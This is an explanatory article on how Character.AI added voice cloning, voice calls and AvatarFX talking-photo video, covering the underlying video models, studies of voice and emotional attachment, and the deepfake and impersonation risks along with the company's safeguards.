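# Character.AI's voice, calls and AvatarFX video: how a text chatbot platform became multimodal, and what risks that added

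## Group chats, voices and calls, 2023–2024

Character.AI is a website and app where people create chatbot characters and talk to them. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in November 2021. Shazeer was a lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models (programs that learn to continue a piece of writing by training on huge amounts of text). De Freitas led the design of the experimental Google chatbot that became LaMDA. They opened a public test version of Character.AI in September 2022, a couple of months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and released a mobile app in May 2023. People installed the app more than 1.7 million times in its first week. The service began with typed conversation, and by the end of 2025 its characters could also speak, take calls and appear in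 video. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

A character on the site is a persona played by a language model. Its maker supplies a name, a picture, a description and a greeting, and can shape it further by adding sample dialogue and rating its replies. The same model can play a ship's computer or a job interviewer, mostly because it receives different text before the conversation starts. Makers can publish their characters for anyone to use, and from the beginning many based them on celebrities and politicians, or on films, games and novels that other people own. In text, a borrowed character only imitates how somebody writes. Later features let users add the person's voice and eventually their face.

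### Group chat

Character.AI first moved beyond its original format in October 2023, when it introduced group chat, a text feature that lets several people and several characters share one conversation. Until then, users could talk to only one character at a time, according to the trade site Voicebot's *Character AI Unveils Generative AI Group Chat* (2023). Quartz's *Multiple People and Bots Are Typing* gave the limits as five characters and five humans. Subscribers paying $9.99 a month got the feature first.

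In a one-to-one chat, the user and the character take turns. With five characters in a group chat, the software has to choose who speaks next, and each character has to respond to lines from other characters and people. Characters can end up talking mostly to one another while the user watches or steers. Maginative's *Character.AI Introduces New Group Chats Feature* describes rooms that mix Napoleon, Tony Stark and the user's friends. It also describes Ship AI, a game popular with Character.AI's staff in which the chatbots play out a text adventure in outer space. De Freitas said that employees sometimes stopped working to use group chats.

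Group chat changes the risks slightly, in both directions. Friends in the group can see what a character writes, which nobody else can in a private chat. But participants have to check the group's settings to find out which members are human, according to Quartz. Quartz also reported a company figure that users were spending an average of two hours a day with the chatbots as of August 2023. The company attributed this partly to the variety of characters people talked to, which group chat put on one screen.

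### Character Voice

In 2023, users could already have replies read aloud through basic text-to-speech. Voicebot's *Character AI Voice* (2024) describes this option as a single generic voice that did not sound real and had no connection to the character. In March 2024, the company released Character Voice, which let users choose from a library of ready-made voices, create new ones from a recording, and search for and use voices made by other people. Users could attach a voice to a particular character or to a single existing chat.

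Users could create a voice by uploading a recording or speaking into their phone's microphone. Digital Trends, in a guide to the feature, puts the necessary length at 10 to 15 seconds of clear audio. Character.AI did not publish its method, but voice-cloning systems of this kind generally use a model already trained on many speakers, which has learned how voices vary in pitch, timbre and pace. The model needs only a short sample to place a new speaker within that range, and can then read out any text in roughly that voice. A clip from an interview or a film would therefore work as well as a recording of the user's own voice.

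The consent rules were much looser than the technique required. The company's general terms of service barred uploads that infringed other people's rights, but in practice uploaders judged for themselves whether the speaker had agreed. There is no public sign of a technical check, such as having the speaker read a random sentence. The best evidence that no effective check existed came later, when safety researchers using teenage test accounts heard characters imitate celebrities' voices.

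OpenAI made the opposite choice the same month, saying on 29 March 2024 that it would limit Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, to a preview with a handful of partners. The partners had to get explicit consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI also barred them from building tools that let individual users create their own voices, and Character Voice was almost exactly such a tool.

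Calling OpenAI cautious and Character.AI reckless would oversimplify the difference between them. OpenAI's restraint did not keep voice cloning from the public, because other companies were already selling it, and OpenAI had a much better-known name to protect in an American election year. A voice inside an entertainment app, on a character that the user knows to be artificial, is also less useful for telephone fraud than a general-purpose cloning service. But Character.AI was working with about the same length of sample as OpenAI, and it put the resulting voices into a shared library, where strangers could give them to characters that the speaker had never heard of. By the summer, according to Digital Trends, the library held more than a million voices, some from the company and the rest from users, which was too many for anyone to check by ear.

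### Character Calls

Character Voice read replies aloud in a conversation that still looked like a text chat. On 27 June 2024 the company launched Character Calls, a free feature in its mobile app that let users and characters talk to each other. The timing was good for publicity because two days earlier, as Reuters noted, OpenAI had delayed the advanced voice mode of its GPT-4o model by a month.

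TechRadar's *Character.AI lets you talk to your favorite (synthetic) people on the phone* described how a call worked. The user opened a chat with a character, tapped a button and spoke, and the character answered aloud. The user could tap to interrupt a long answer and could go back to typing at any point. Calls worked in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The company suggested using them to practise a language, rehearse a job interview or play a role-playing game. Its announcement, quoted by Fisher (2024) in *Look Who's Talking! Character.AI Launches Two-Way Avatar Conversation Feature*, promised an experience "like having a phone call with a friend". GamesBeat's *Character.ai lets users voice chat with real or fictional AI-powered Characters* pointed out that users could make characters that emulate real people, so a caller could be talking to a copy of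 a living person.

Character.AI did not disclose the architecture of its calls. In 2024 there were two obvious ways to build them. A developer could chain three programs, one to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write the reply, and text-to-speech to read it aloud. Or a single model could take in sound and produce sound, as GPT-4o did. In a chain, each step adds delay, and the language model receives only a transcript, which leaves out whether the user is laughing or crying. Character.AI's users had to tap to interrupt, could switch easily between calls and typing, and could use voices from the existing library. These features fit a chain better, but that is a guess from the outside.

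TestingCatalog's *Character AI launches Character Calls, hits 20 million calls milestone* reported that more than 3 million people had made over 20 million calls during the feature's initial release, or about seven each. The company did not say how long calls lasted or how many people were still calling after the first week, so its figures are evidence of a lot of curiosity but little else. It still offers users a choice between typing and live voice calls, according to its Google Play listing, *Character AI*.

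### Whether a voice deepens attachment

A common worry is that people grow more attached to a chatbot they can hear. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) calls the move from text to voice "a discontinuous jump in risk". It argues that listeners automatically take intonation, accent and emotional tone as signs of who is speaking and what they intend, even when they know that the speaker is a machine. The paper cites an experiment in which spoken replies persuaded people more than the same kind of reply in text, and usage data in which voice conversations contained more emotional cues.

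That account of perception is reasonable, but the best test so far gives little support for extending it to loneliness or dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned participants to nine groups, combining three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice, or a livelier, engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants were to talk to the chatbot for about five minutes a day. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the teams registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

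In their abstract, revised in October 2025, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the conditions they assigned. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) likewise describes the trial as showing no significant effect of voice on loneliness or socialising. The first version, from March 2025, said that participants were on average less lonely afterwards, especially those with the engaging voice, and many news reports still rely on it. But every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how loneliness would have changed over the month without one.

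The effects in that first version were tiny in any case. In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues report that the strongest interaction effect in that version's main regression table had a coefficient of 0.05. They treat this as a correlation of about the same size, which would account for roughly 0.25% of the differences between people. By comparison, participants' loneliness at the start had a coefficient of 0.877 in predicting their loneliness at the end.

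Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse, whichever version they had. The researchers did not assign that time, however, and Ophir and colleagues argue that the causation may run the other way, with distressed people turning to the chatbot more. One of their arguments for this is weak. They say the analysis would count use as harmful for a very lonely heavy user who improved a great deal but still ended up lonelier than most. But the regression holds the starting score fixed, so someone who improved that much would count in the chatbot's favour. Their broader point still holds, because a person whose month goes badly may both become lonelier and open the app more often, and adjusting for the starting score cannot remove that effect.

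Other experiments have found similar results for voice. In *Future You* (2025), participants talked with an AI-generated version of their future self by text, by voice or through an animated avatar. Their hopefulness rose by 0.33 points with text and by 0.37 with either voice or avatar, but did not change in a control group. Voice and text also had some separate effects, as people reported more energy with voice and felt less overwhelmed with text.

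These findings apply only partly to Character.AI. The trial used a general assistant with no persona, and the researchers picked the voice. Character.AI users pick the character, often one they already love from a game or series, and may also choose or make the voice. Choice seems to matter. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned the partner at random. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Among the 981 trial participants, they also found that daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. Role-play with a favourite character is likely to turn personal far more often than questions to an assistant.

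Usage time differs even more. Trial participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user stayed under 28. If the company's figure of two hours was right, the average Character.AI user in 2023 spent more than twenty times as long as the average participant, even before the characters had custom voices. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed Character.AI users and found that companionship use was associated with lower well-being, especially when people used the chatbots intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little human support. A survey cannot establish which came first, but both studies suggest that time and intimacy matter more than the channel. If voice does harm on a platform like this, it is most likely because calls keep people talking for longer or lead them to talk about more personal things. A trial that asked for five minutes a day was unlikely to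 detect this.

### The Google deal

On 2 August 2024, five weeks after the launch of Calls, Shazeer and De Freitas left for Google along with part of the research team. Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology, in a deal that the Wall Street Journal later put at $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept the app and its users but lost the founders who knew best how to build the models behind it. The company said it would rely more on other developers' models and focus on tuning them and building new product features. That autumn its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that the company had stopped competing to train large language models because it had become too expensive.

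Character.AI's move into sound and pictures was under way before the deal, with Character Voice and Calls. After the deal, the company could no longer hope to have the best language model, so it had to compete instead on what users could do with a character. Its next large project was AvatarFX, a video model that makes a still picture move and talk in time with synthetic speech.

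## How AvatarFX and real-time video characters work, 2025

Character.AI announced AvatarFX on 22 April 2025 and opened it to a small group of testers. It could turn a single picture of a person, cartoon character or pet into a video of the figure speaking or singing. The company had trained the model on everything from realistic humans to "inanimate objects with faces".

### What the company disclosed about AvatarFX

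Character.AI's announcement, which C# Corner's *CharacterAI Launches AvatarFX AI Video Model for Lifelike Chatbots* reproduces almost word for word, describes the technology in a few sentences. AvatarFX is a flow-based diffusion model that uses a diffusion transformer. Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture in repeated steps, and here a transformer performs each step. Character.AI's text-to-speech software produces the voice, and the audio controls how the lips, head and body move. The company used distillation (training a faster model to reproduce a slower one's results) to reduce the number of steps and so the cost of each video. SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI unveils AvatarFX to make images into lifelike chatbots* (2025) reported that this did not degrade quality, but the announcement claimed only "minimal loss".

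AvatarFX could also make long videos and show several speakers taking turns. The company credited "a novel inference strategy" with keeping the picture consistent over any length, but did not explain the strategy. It also did not disclose the model's size, training compute or any test results. ETCentric's *Character.AI Introduces New Video Generator in Closed Beta* (2025) pointed out that the company left out the resolution and length of the videos too.

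It is also unclear whether Character.AI started from someone else's model. ETCentric quotes a press report that the company built the base model from the ground up, but the same report wrongly expands DiT as "Document Image Transformer", a different kind of model. The announcement mentions a "parameter-efficient training pipeline", which usually means adjusting a small part of an existing model, but this is only a hint that Character.AI did so.

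In June 2025, two Character.AI researchers published a much fuller account of the company's video work. *TalkingMachines* (Low and Wang, 2025) describes a system that animates a character live during a conversation, but Low and Wang do not present it as a description of AvatarFX. Moen (2025) later wrote on the company's blog, in *Character.AI Unveils Real-Time AI Video Technology with TalkingMachines*, that TalkingMachines builds on AvatarFX, which could mean shared code or just shared experience. The details below therefore apply to TalkingMachines, and AvatarFX may differ on any of them.

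### From noise to a talking face

Low and Wang started with WAN 2.1, an openly available model from Alibaba that turns a picture and a text prompt into silent video. It has 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The parts they added for sound brought the total to 18 billion.

The model works on compressed video. A separate network compresses a clip of 81 frames into 21 "latent" frames, and its decoder turns the finished latent frames back into pixels. WAN 2.1 video normally plays at 16 frames per second, so 81 frames last about five seconds.

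The researchers trained the model by flow matching. They took a real compressed clip, x_1, and a block of random noise of the same size, x_0, and mixed them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = t·x_1 + (1 − t)·x_0

The mixture changes from pure noise at t = 0 to the real clip at t = 1, at a constant velocity of x_1 − x_0. The network receives the mixture, t, and the text, picture and sound that go with the clip, and predicts the velocity. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction.

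Suppose one number in the real clip is 0.8 and the matching number in the noise is −0.4. A quarter of the way from the noise to the clip, the mixture is −0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.2. Moving at that velocity for the remaining three-quarters adds 0.9, which gives 0.8.

To make a new video, the program starts from noise, takes a short step along the velocity the network predicts, predicts again from the new position, and repeats. One step would be enough if the prediction were perfect, but the network's early predictions average over the many different videos that the same noise could lead to.

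The model takes in sound through attention, which lets each part of a transformer's input draw on other parts. Each latent frame can draw only on the sound within a window of five latent frames centred on itself, or a little over a second at 16 frames per second. Lip movements depend mostly on the sound at that moment, so the narrow window makes the link between sound and lips easier to learn. A mask also directs the sound's influence towards the face, which reduces interference from the background.

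A character on a call has to look as if it is listening when the user talks. Low and Wang labelled the faces in their training clips as speaking or silent using SyncNet, a model that scores how well a mouth matches a soundtrack. In clips with several faces, they treated the one with the highest score as the speaker. For silent faces, they replaced the sound with a special signal, such as a row of zeros. They removed dubbed clips by hand because a dubbed actor's mouth doesn't match the sound, so the actor could be mislabelled as silent. During a call, the system sends the silence signal while the user is talking. It can also switch the signal between faces so that two characters in one picture take turns.

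### Streaming the video

A standard video model cannot be used for live conversation because each frame depends on later frames as well as earlier ones, so the model has to finish the whole clip before it can show the first frame. Low and Wang instead divided the 21 latent frames into seven chunks of three and trained the model to produce the chunks in order. Frames within a chunk can influence one another in both directions, but the only other frames they can draw on are those in the previous chunk and the first chunk, which contains the reference picture.

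The sixth chunk, for example, covers latent frames 16 to 18. Besides its own frames, it uses only frames 1 to 3 and 13 to 15, for a total of nine. A chunk ten minutes into a call would also use nine. The system stores and reuses its intermediate results for the two earlier chunks, so the memory and computation needed per chunk don't grow as the call goes on.

The first chunk serves to limit drift. A model that only continued from its own latest output would carry forward every small mistake and add new ones, until the face no longer looked like the original. The reference picture gives the model a clean copy to work from for each new chunk. The drawback is a very short memory. If a character takes off a hat, the previous chunk shows a bare head while the reference picture still shows the hat, and the model has nothing in between to resolve the conflict. This is a minor problem for a face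 that mostly talks and nods, but it would be a serious problem for a story with events.

Low and Wang say that streams can run indefinitely without errors building up. Their evidence is a set of demonstration videos, and they publish no measurements of picture quality over a long call.

### Distillation and its price

Before distillation, the model had to run 24 times for each piece of video. It took 12 steps and ran twice at each, once with the prompts and once without, because exaggerating the difference between the two results makes the video follow the prompts more closely. Low and Wang cut the total to two runs.

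They used distribution matching distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to produce videos that are, as a group, hard to tell from those of a slow "teacher" model. The student does not have to copy the path the teacher takes from a particular block of noise to a particular video. Formally, training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p_gen ‖ p_data), which measures how far the student's distribution of videos is from the target distribution.

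The method adds noise to a video from the student and has two other networks estimate how to remove it. One estimates the change that would make the video more like the target data, and the other estimates the change that would make it more typical of the student's current output. The difference between these estimates gives the direction in which to adjust the student. This form of the divergence heavily penalises videos that are unlikely under the target distribution, but only lightly penalises missing variety. This trade-off suits a talking character, because a caller will notice a deformed mouth long before a limited range of gestures.

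Low and Wang tested four versions of the student, with chunks of three or seven latent frames and with two or four steps. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how much the generated videos differ statistically from real ones. Sync-C and Sync-D are SyncNet's scores for lip movement.

| Steps | Latent frames per chunk | H100 GPUs, including one for decoding | FVD (lower is better) | Sync-D (lower is better) | Sync-C (higher is better) |
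|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 238.1 | 8.73 | 5.83 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 215.4 | 8.55 | 5.89 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 235.1 | 8.77 | 6.13 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 208.2 | 8.94 | 6.28 |

The smallest setup runs on two Nvidia H100 GPUs instead of five, and its FVD is about 14% worse. Most of that loss comes from cutting the number of steps from four to two, which raised FVD by 27 points with large chunks and 23 with small ones. Shrinking the chunks raised it by only 7 points at four steps and 3 at two. A developer with three GPUs would therefore get a better picture from small chunks and four steps than from large chunks and two steps. The lip-sync scores hardly change between versions, and the five-GPU version has the best Sync-C but the worst Sync-D.

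These results have large gaps. The comparison leaves out the 24-evaluation teacher, so it cannot show how much distillation reduced quality overall. It also includes no rival system. The test videos came from an internal collection that outsiders cannot use. Most showed realistic people talking, so the claim to animate anime and 3D characters equally well relies on the demonstrations.

Low and Wang trained the model in three stages, using 128 H100s for one day to adapt WAN 2.1 to videos of people at a new resolution, 384 for five days to teach it to follow sound, and 128 for ten days to distil it. The total was 3,328 GPU-days, or just under 80,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $200,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. That estimate excludes failed experiments, staff and the original training of WAN 2.1. Character.AI had given up training its own large language models because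 of the expense, but it could afford to work on video this way.

### The video calls that never launched

Low and Wang connected the model to an existing audio language model to make a working video call. The user's browser sends their speech to the language model, which generates a spoken answer. The answer goes to the video server, which streams the animated character back with the sound. One GPU runs the diffusion model while another decodes the previous chunk, because decoding on the same GPU would take up about 30% of the time. The call worked on computers and phones, and Low and Wang state on their project page that they recorded all the demonstration videos live.

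The system counted as real-time if it produced each chunk of video in less time than the chunk took to play. That speed keeps the picture from freezing, but a caller also cares about how long the character takes to answer, and no figure is reported for that delay.

Characters, a newer commercial service from the video company Runway that also animates a single image during a live conversation, gives a better idea of the delay. It was open to users by May 2026, according to Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026). *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 2.1 seconds per conversational turn, compared with an average gap of about 0.2 seconds between human speakers. Runway's pipeline accounts for only 0.49 seconds of that delay. Most of the rest probably comes from the external voice agent that generates the replies,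 so faster video alone would not make these calls feel natural.

Runway's model has about 57 billion parameters, three times as many as TalkingMachines, and produces nearly three times as many pixels per frame. But it handles memory in much the same way, with a fixed store written at the start of the session and a moving window of six latent frames. It takes four denoising passes for each latent frame and runs on four H100s, half as many as at launch. Over seven weeks of public use, it averaged more than 23.5 frames per second, close to its target of 24, in 99.5% of sessions that streamed for at least a second. Low and Wang had no comparable data because the public never used their system.

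Character.AI said in July 2025 that it was working to bring the technology to its platform. Neowin's *Character.AI unveils TalkingMachines for real-time, "FaceTime-style" video generation* noted that nobody could yet use it in the app, and there is no public sign that this has changed. In May 2026, the company's Google Play listing, *Character AI*, still advertised voice calls but did not mention video. In July 2026 the company released three AI-assisted drama series for phones, which Vivek (2026) described in *Microdramas are booming, and Character.AI is turning it into a two-way obsession*. Viewers could chat with the characters after each episode, but these chats were not live video calls.

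The company has not explained the delay, but cost is a likely reason. If each caller needed two H100s, an hour of conversation would cost about $5 at the price assumed above, and two hours would use up a $9.99 monthly subscription. By contrast, Character.AI offered voice calls for free. The hardware requirement has since fallen. ComfyUI Wiki's *Avatar-Forever* (2026) describes a 22-billion-parameter model that streams talking characters at 27 frames per second on one H100. Character.AI's models are among the assets in the pending sale, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), so a new owner could still pursue the idea.

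### Ovi

Low and Wang thought the main weakness of TalkingMachines was that they introduced sound late in its training. They had attached a large audio module to WAN 2.1, a model trained to make silent video, and trained the module on relatively little data. They expected this to hurt performance in more varied or difficult scenes, and suggested training on sound and video together from an earlier stage.

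Their next model, described in *Ovi* (Low, Wang and Katyal, 2025), went some way towards this by generating the picture and soundtrack together, including speech, sound effects and music. It has 11 billion parameters in two matching networks. The video network started from a 5-billion-parameter version of WAN 2.2, and the researchers trained the audio network from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of sound. They then trained the two together on millions of videos.

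The networks exchange information in both directions at each of their 30 layers, so a voice can affect a face, and a drumstick hitting a drum can affect the sound. A five-second clip has 31 latent video frames but 157 audio units, so the researchers multiplied the audio positions by 31/157, or about 0.197, to line up sounds and pictures from the same moment. Ovi needs no face mask because it learns from the data which sounds belong to which parts of the picture. The researchers found that even a small amount of out-of-sync data could harm the lip movements, so they used SyncNet to filter out poorly matched speech clips.

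In a blind comparison, 50 people clearly preferred Ovi to two other open systems for sound, picture and synchronisation. The researchers aimed to match Google's Veo 3, a closed model, but did not include it in the comparison. Ovi's picture quality was slightly worse than that of the original WAN 2.2, which the researchers attributed to their narrower training data.

Ovi is too slow for live calls. Its first version took about 83 seconds to make a five-second clip on a single high-end GPU, according to Low and colleagues' code repository. A November 2025 update extended the clips to ten seconds and raised the resolution from 720×720 to 960×960.

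Character.AI released the Ovi model to the public, which it had not done with AvatarFX. The *Ovi* project page announces the release of the full trained weights and the code to run them, and the repository includes a script for downloading both. A compressed version runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which some gaming computers have. Ovi takes a written prompt and, optionally, a starting picture, but no voice recording. Users can therefore make a photograph of a real person talk, though not in a voice copied from a recording, on their own computers and without going through Character.AI.

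## Public release, photos of real people and the deepfake concern, 2025–2026

Unlike Ovi, AvatarFX ran only on Character.AI's servers, so the company could decide who used it and which pictures it accepted. Testers got access on 22 April 2025 and paying subscribers in May. On 2 June the company opened it to everyone, with a limit of five videos a day, according to *Chatbot platform Character AI unveils video generation social feeds*, BusinessGhana's repost of a TechCrunch report.

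### Making and sharing a video

To make a video, a user uploaded a character's existing portrait or any other image, chose a voice, typed what the figure should say and generated the clip. Accounts of the audio option differ. The Decoder's *Character.AI moves toward social networking with animated AI avatars* describes uploading a soundtrack instead of typing dialogue. BusinessGhana describes uploading a clip to shape the sound of the voice, and adds that this did not work well enough to test at launch. A user with a soundtrack could make a face mouth any recording, including one cloned with other software, while a voice sample would let them clone a voice within Character.AI, as Character Voice already allowed.

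Press accounts of the other features announced that day are muddled, but the company's own post, which C# Corner's *Character.AI Launches Multi-Modal Features to Power the Future of Storytelling* restates closely, is clearer. Scenes were prewritten interactive storylines that users entered with a character of their choice. Users could not publish their own Scenes at first, but the company promised to allow this later in the summer. BusinessGhana reports that people could turn AvatarFX videos into Scenes, but the company's post does not mention this.

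Streams were generated conversations between two characters. The user picked the characters and a topic, then pressed play. The Decoder shows a screen that pairs George Washington with Dracula for a debate. The company said characters would soon start Streams on their own. Another tool, Imagine Animated Chats, let subscribers turn an existing chat into an animated clip on their phones and post it on Character.AI or elsewhere.

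The Feed collected all of this on one scrolling page. *Character.AI is adding a social feed to its app* (Mehta, 2025) reports that it came to the website in June and to the mobile apps on 4 August. ETCentric's *Character.AI Launches AI-First Social Platform Named 'Feed'* lists five kinds of post: excerpts from chats, cards introducing characters, Streams, AvatarFX videos, and images generated from a chat. Users could follow, like and comment. They could also continue the conversation in somebody else's post or rework its scenario.

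### The case against animating photos

TechCrunch's *Character.AI unveils AvatarFX, an AI video model to create lifelike chatbots* (2025) raised the deepfake concern when the model was announced. AvatarFX could generate video from an existing picture, so a user could upload a photo of a celebrity, or of someone they knew, and make a realistic video of that person saying something incriminating. The article acknowledged that convincing deepfakes were already possible, but argued that putting the technique in a popular consumer app made irresponsible use more likely.

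Animating a photo of a real person was not new. Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 included a deepfake that animated a single photo of one person with the movements of another. But AvatarFX needed only one picture and a web browser, while other ways of making deepfakes could take more work. ASIS International, a security industry body, summarises research on downloadable models built to produce fake images of particular people. Building one took as few as 20 pictures of the target, a consumer-grade computer and 15 minutes of processing. People had downloaded such models almost 15 million times since 2022, and 96% of the models targeted identifiable women, some of them social media users with small followings.

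That comparison overstates the change, because commercial services had already removed most of the work. TechRadar's *Character.AI's newest feature can bring a picture to uncanny life* names HeyGen, Synthesia and Runway as precedents. Character.AI added a free tool to a service whose more than 20 million users, many of them teenagers, were already used to making characters out of real people. According to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, under-18s could still make videos after the company ended their open-ended chats in November 2025.

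Cases from schools show how teenagers use similar tools. Futurism's *Dog Ate My Morals* describes students using AI to put their teachers in compromising videos, which led one Texas school district to threaten discipline and possible legal action. 404 Media reported that a boy at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania allegedly paid $250 for a subscription to Movely, an App Store app, and made sexual images of five classmates. Neither case involved Character.AI, but a filter for celebrities would not have protected these teachers and classmates.

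A feed gives a video like this an audience. ETCentric's *Character.AI Goes Wide with AvatarFX, Adds Mobile Features* quotes the company telling creators that AvatarFX could help them attract followers, and a recognisable face is an easy way to get attention. If other people rework the post, deleting the original may leave their versions up. The company can, however, inspect what people publish on its own pages. Users could hide or flag posts on the Feed, and a Trust & Safety team was to monitor it, according to Neowin's *Character.AI's mobile app is getting a social feed*. These checks don't cover a clip sent straight to a class group chat.

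### Characters of dead teenagers

Character.AI had trouble keeping real people's identities off its platform well before it had video. In October 2024, Drew Crecente found a character with the name and yearbook photo of his daughter Jennifer, whom an ex-boyfriend had murdered in 2006, when she was 18. Crecente opened a case with the company, which confirmed it was investigating but did not immediately resolve the case, according to an ADWEEK report in the AI Incident Database. Character.AI then removed the character for breaking its rule against impersonation.

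Later that month the Telegraph found characters based on two British girls. Brianna Ghey was 16 when two other teenagers murdered her in 2023. Molly Russell was 14 when she took her own life in 2017, after seeing material about suicide and self-harm online. The company deleted these characters too.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, responded on 8 November 2024 with an open letter explaining that the Online Safety Act applies to services where users make chatbots and share them with others, and that the Act treats those chatbots' output like anything else users post. This made clear that a company like Character.AI had duties under the Act, but a chatbot of a dead child did not necessarily breach them. The Act deals with illegal content and content harmful to children, and a polite imitation of a murdered girl could be neither, however much it hurt her family.

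After those removals, CNN found a character based on the gunman in the Uvalde school shooting, with a mirror selfie he had taken as its picture, Futurism reported. The Crecente and Uvalde characters both used real photos, and AvatarFX could animate a character's portrait as easily as any other picture. Nobody has shown whether its filters would have blocked these two photos.

### What the safeguards could miss

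Character.AI announced a set of safeguards along with the model. TechCrunch noted at the time that there was no way to verify how well they worked, since few people had access.

The company said it would block videos made from photos of minors, high-profile politicians and other notable figures. Software that estimates age from a face makes the most mistakes near the cut-off, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look much the same. Recognising famous people is easier. A typical system converts a face into numbers and compares them with stored entries for known people, so it cannot recognise private individuals, such as a teacher or an ex-girlfriend, who are not on its list. To add every private individual, the company would have to collect the faces of people who had never used its service, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

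Private people therefore had to rely on a different safeguard. According to C# Corner, AI would alter photos of humans so that the individuals were no longer recognisable. This is strict on paper, since it would change even a user's own selfie. But friends and classmates may still recognise the person, because people can identify a familiar face from a much poorer picture than a stranger's. They may also know the person's hair, jacket or bedroom wall, and the user can always put the person's name in the script.

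BusinessGhana's repost contains what appears to be the only published hands-on test of these filters. TechCrunch uploaded a photo of Mark Zuckerberg in June 2025, and the software returned an uncanny, altered version of his face. This partly protected his likeness, but the company had promised in April to block notable people outright. The report says both that the platform blocks photos of real people and that it obscures their likeness, which is confusing because a blocked photo would not need altering.

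The filter did not flag an illustration of Elon Musk. The report argues that such a video is less likely to deceive anyone because it is plainly an animated drawing. That is true of this example, but a realistic painting or a heavily edited selfie falls somewhere between a photo and a drawing, and the filter has to classify it as one or the other. A cartoon can also humiliate someone even if nobody believes it is real.

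Trying a single photo also reveals little about a filter's reliability, because a filter that missed one face in four would still pass a one-photo test three times out of four.

The company also filtered users' written dialogue. This should catch threats and explicit language, but many damaging lines look harmless as text. "I changed the grades for money" reads as ordinary fiction, but it could harm a real teacher who appeared to say it. The software would have to transcribe uploaded audio before it could check the words, and the company did not say whether it did so.

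Every video was to carry a watermark showing that it was not real footage. BusinessGhana acknowledged that people could get around this, and cropping or covering a visible mark takes little skill. The announcement did not mention a hidden signal that might survive such editing. Even an intact watermark only prevents deception, so it does little to help a student whose classmates are passing round a degrading video.

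The last safeguard was a one-strike policy for breaking the terms of use, which prohibited impersonation and bullying. This could deter a creator with a large following, but it would worry someone with a new free account much less. The company would also have to find out about a violation before it could act. If the video circulated privately, the victim would usually have to see it, work out where it came from and complain.

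Other companion apps also seem to rely heavily on complaints. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) identified 489 such apps and examined 30 closely. Of those 30, 14 let users base a companion on an uploaded image of a real person and three accepted a voice recording, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*. Brigham told Indicator that the apps seemed to depend mainly on reports from the people affected. The researchers also found almost 150 advertisements on Meta's platforms promoting avatars that looked like "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't".

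When an app required a photo, Brigham and colleagues uploaded a screenshot of its interface to avoid introducing new content. Their count therefore shows what the apps invite users to do, but it is little evidence of how well any hidden face filter works. Some of these apps advertised the misuse, whereas Character.AI had at least announced a way to disguise private people's faces before the public could use its tool.

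As of early December 2026, there appears to be no fuller independent test of AvatarFX's safeguards and no documented case of someone using it to make a harmful deepfake. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence in the company's favour. The filters may have worked, or people who wanted deepfakes may have used other tools. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that most of those attacks had links to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Some misuse of AvatarFX could also have gone unnoticed, because viewers cannot tell which program made a clip once its watermark is cropped off.

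### Asking the person first

OpenAI's Sora video app, which ran from September 2025 to April 2026, was designed to let people control who could use their likeness. To make their likeness available, a person recorded a short video and audio sample, which OpenAI used to check their identity. They could keep the likeness to themselves or share it with chosen people, mutual followers or everyone. They could also withdraw permission later and remove videos that included them. Google's personal avatars, introduced in 2026, are more restrictive, because account holders can use only their own likeness.

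Companies that sell talking avatars have similar rules. Synthesia asks for a photo and a consent video with a passcode, and the person in the video has to match the photo. According to *Avatar V* (2026), HeyGen requires verification from the person an avatar represents, and that person can later ask for the avatar to be removed.

These systems handle uncertainty differently from AvatarFX. Synthesia won't make an avatar unless it can match the photo to the person giving consent, whereas AvatarFX will make a video of a real person if Character.AI's software fails to detect that the picture shows one.

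Consent checks can also fail. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it got past Sora's identity check within a day of the launch. Sora also allowed videos of dead historical figures, who could not have recorded their consent. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025 after users made disrespectful videos and his estate objected. A rule requiring the subject's own consent would have prevented those videos, but it would also stop someone from animating an old photo of their grandmother.

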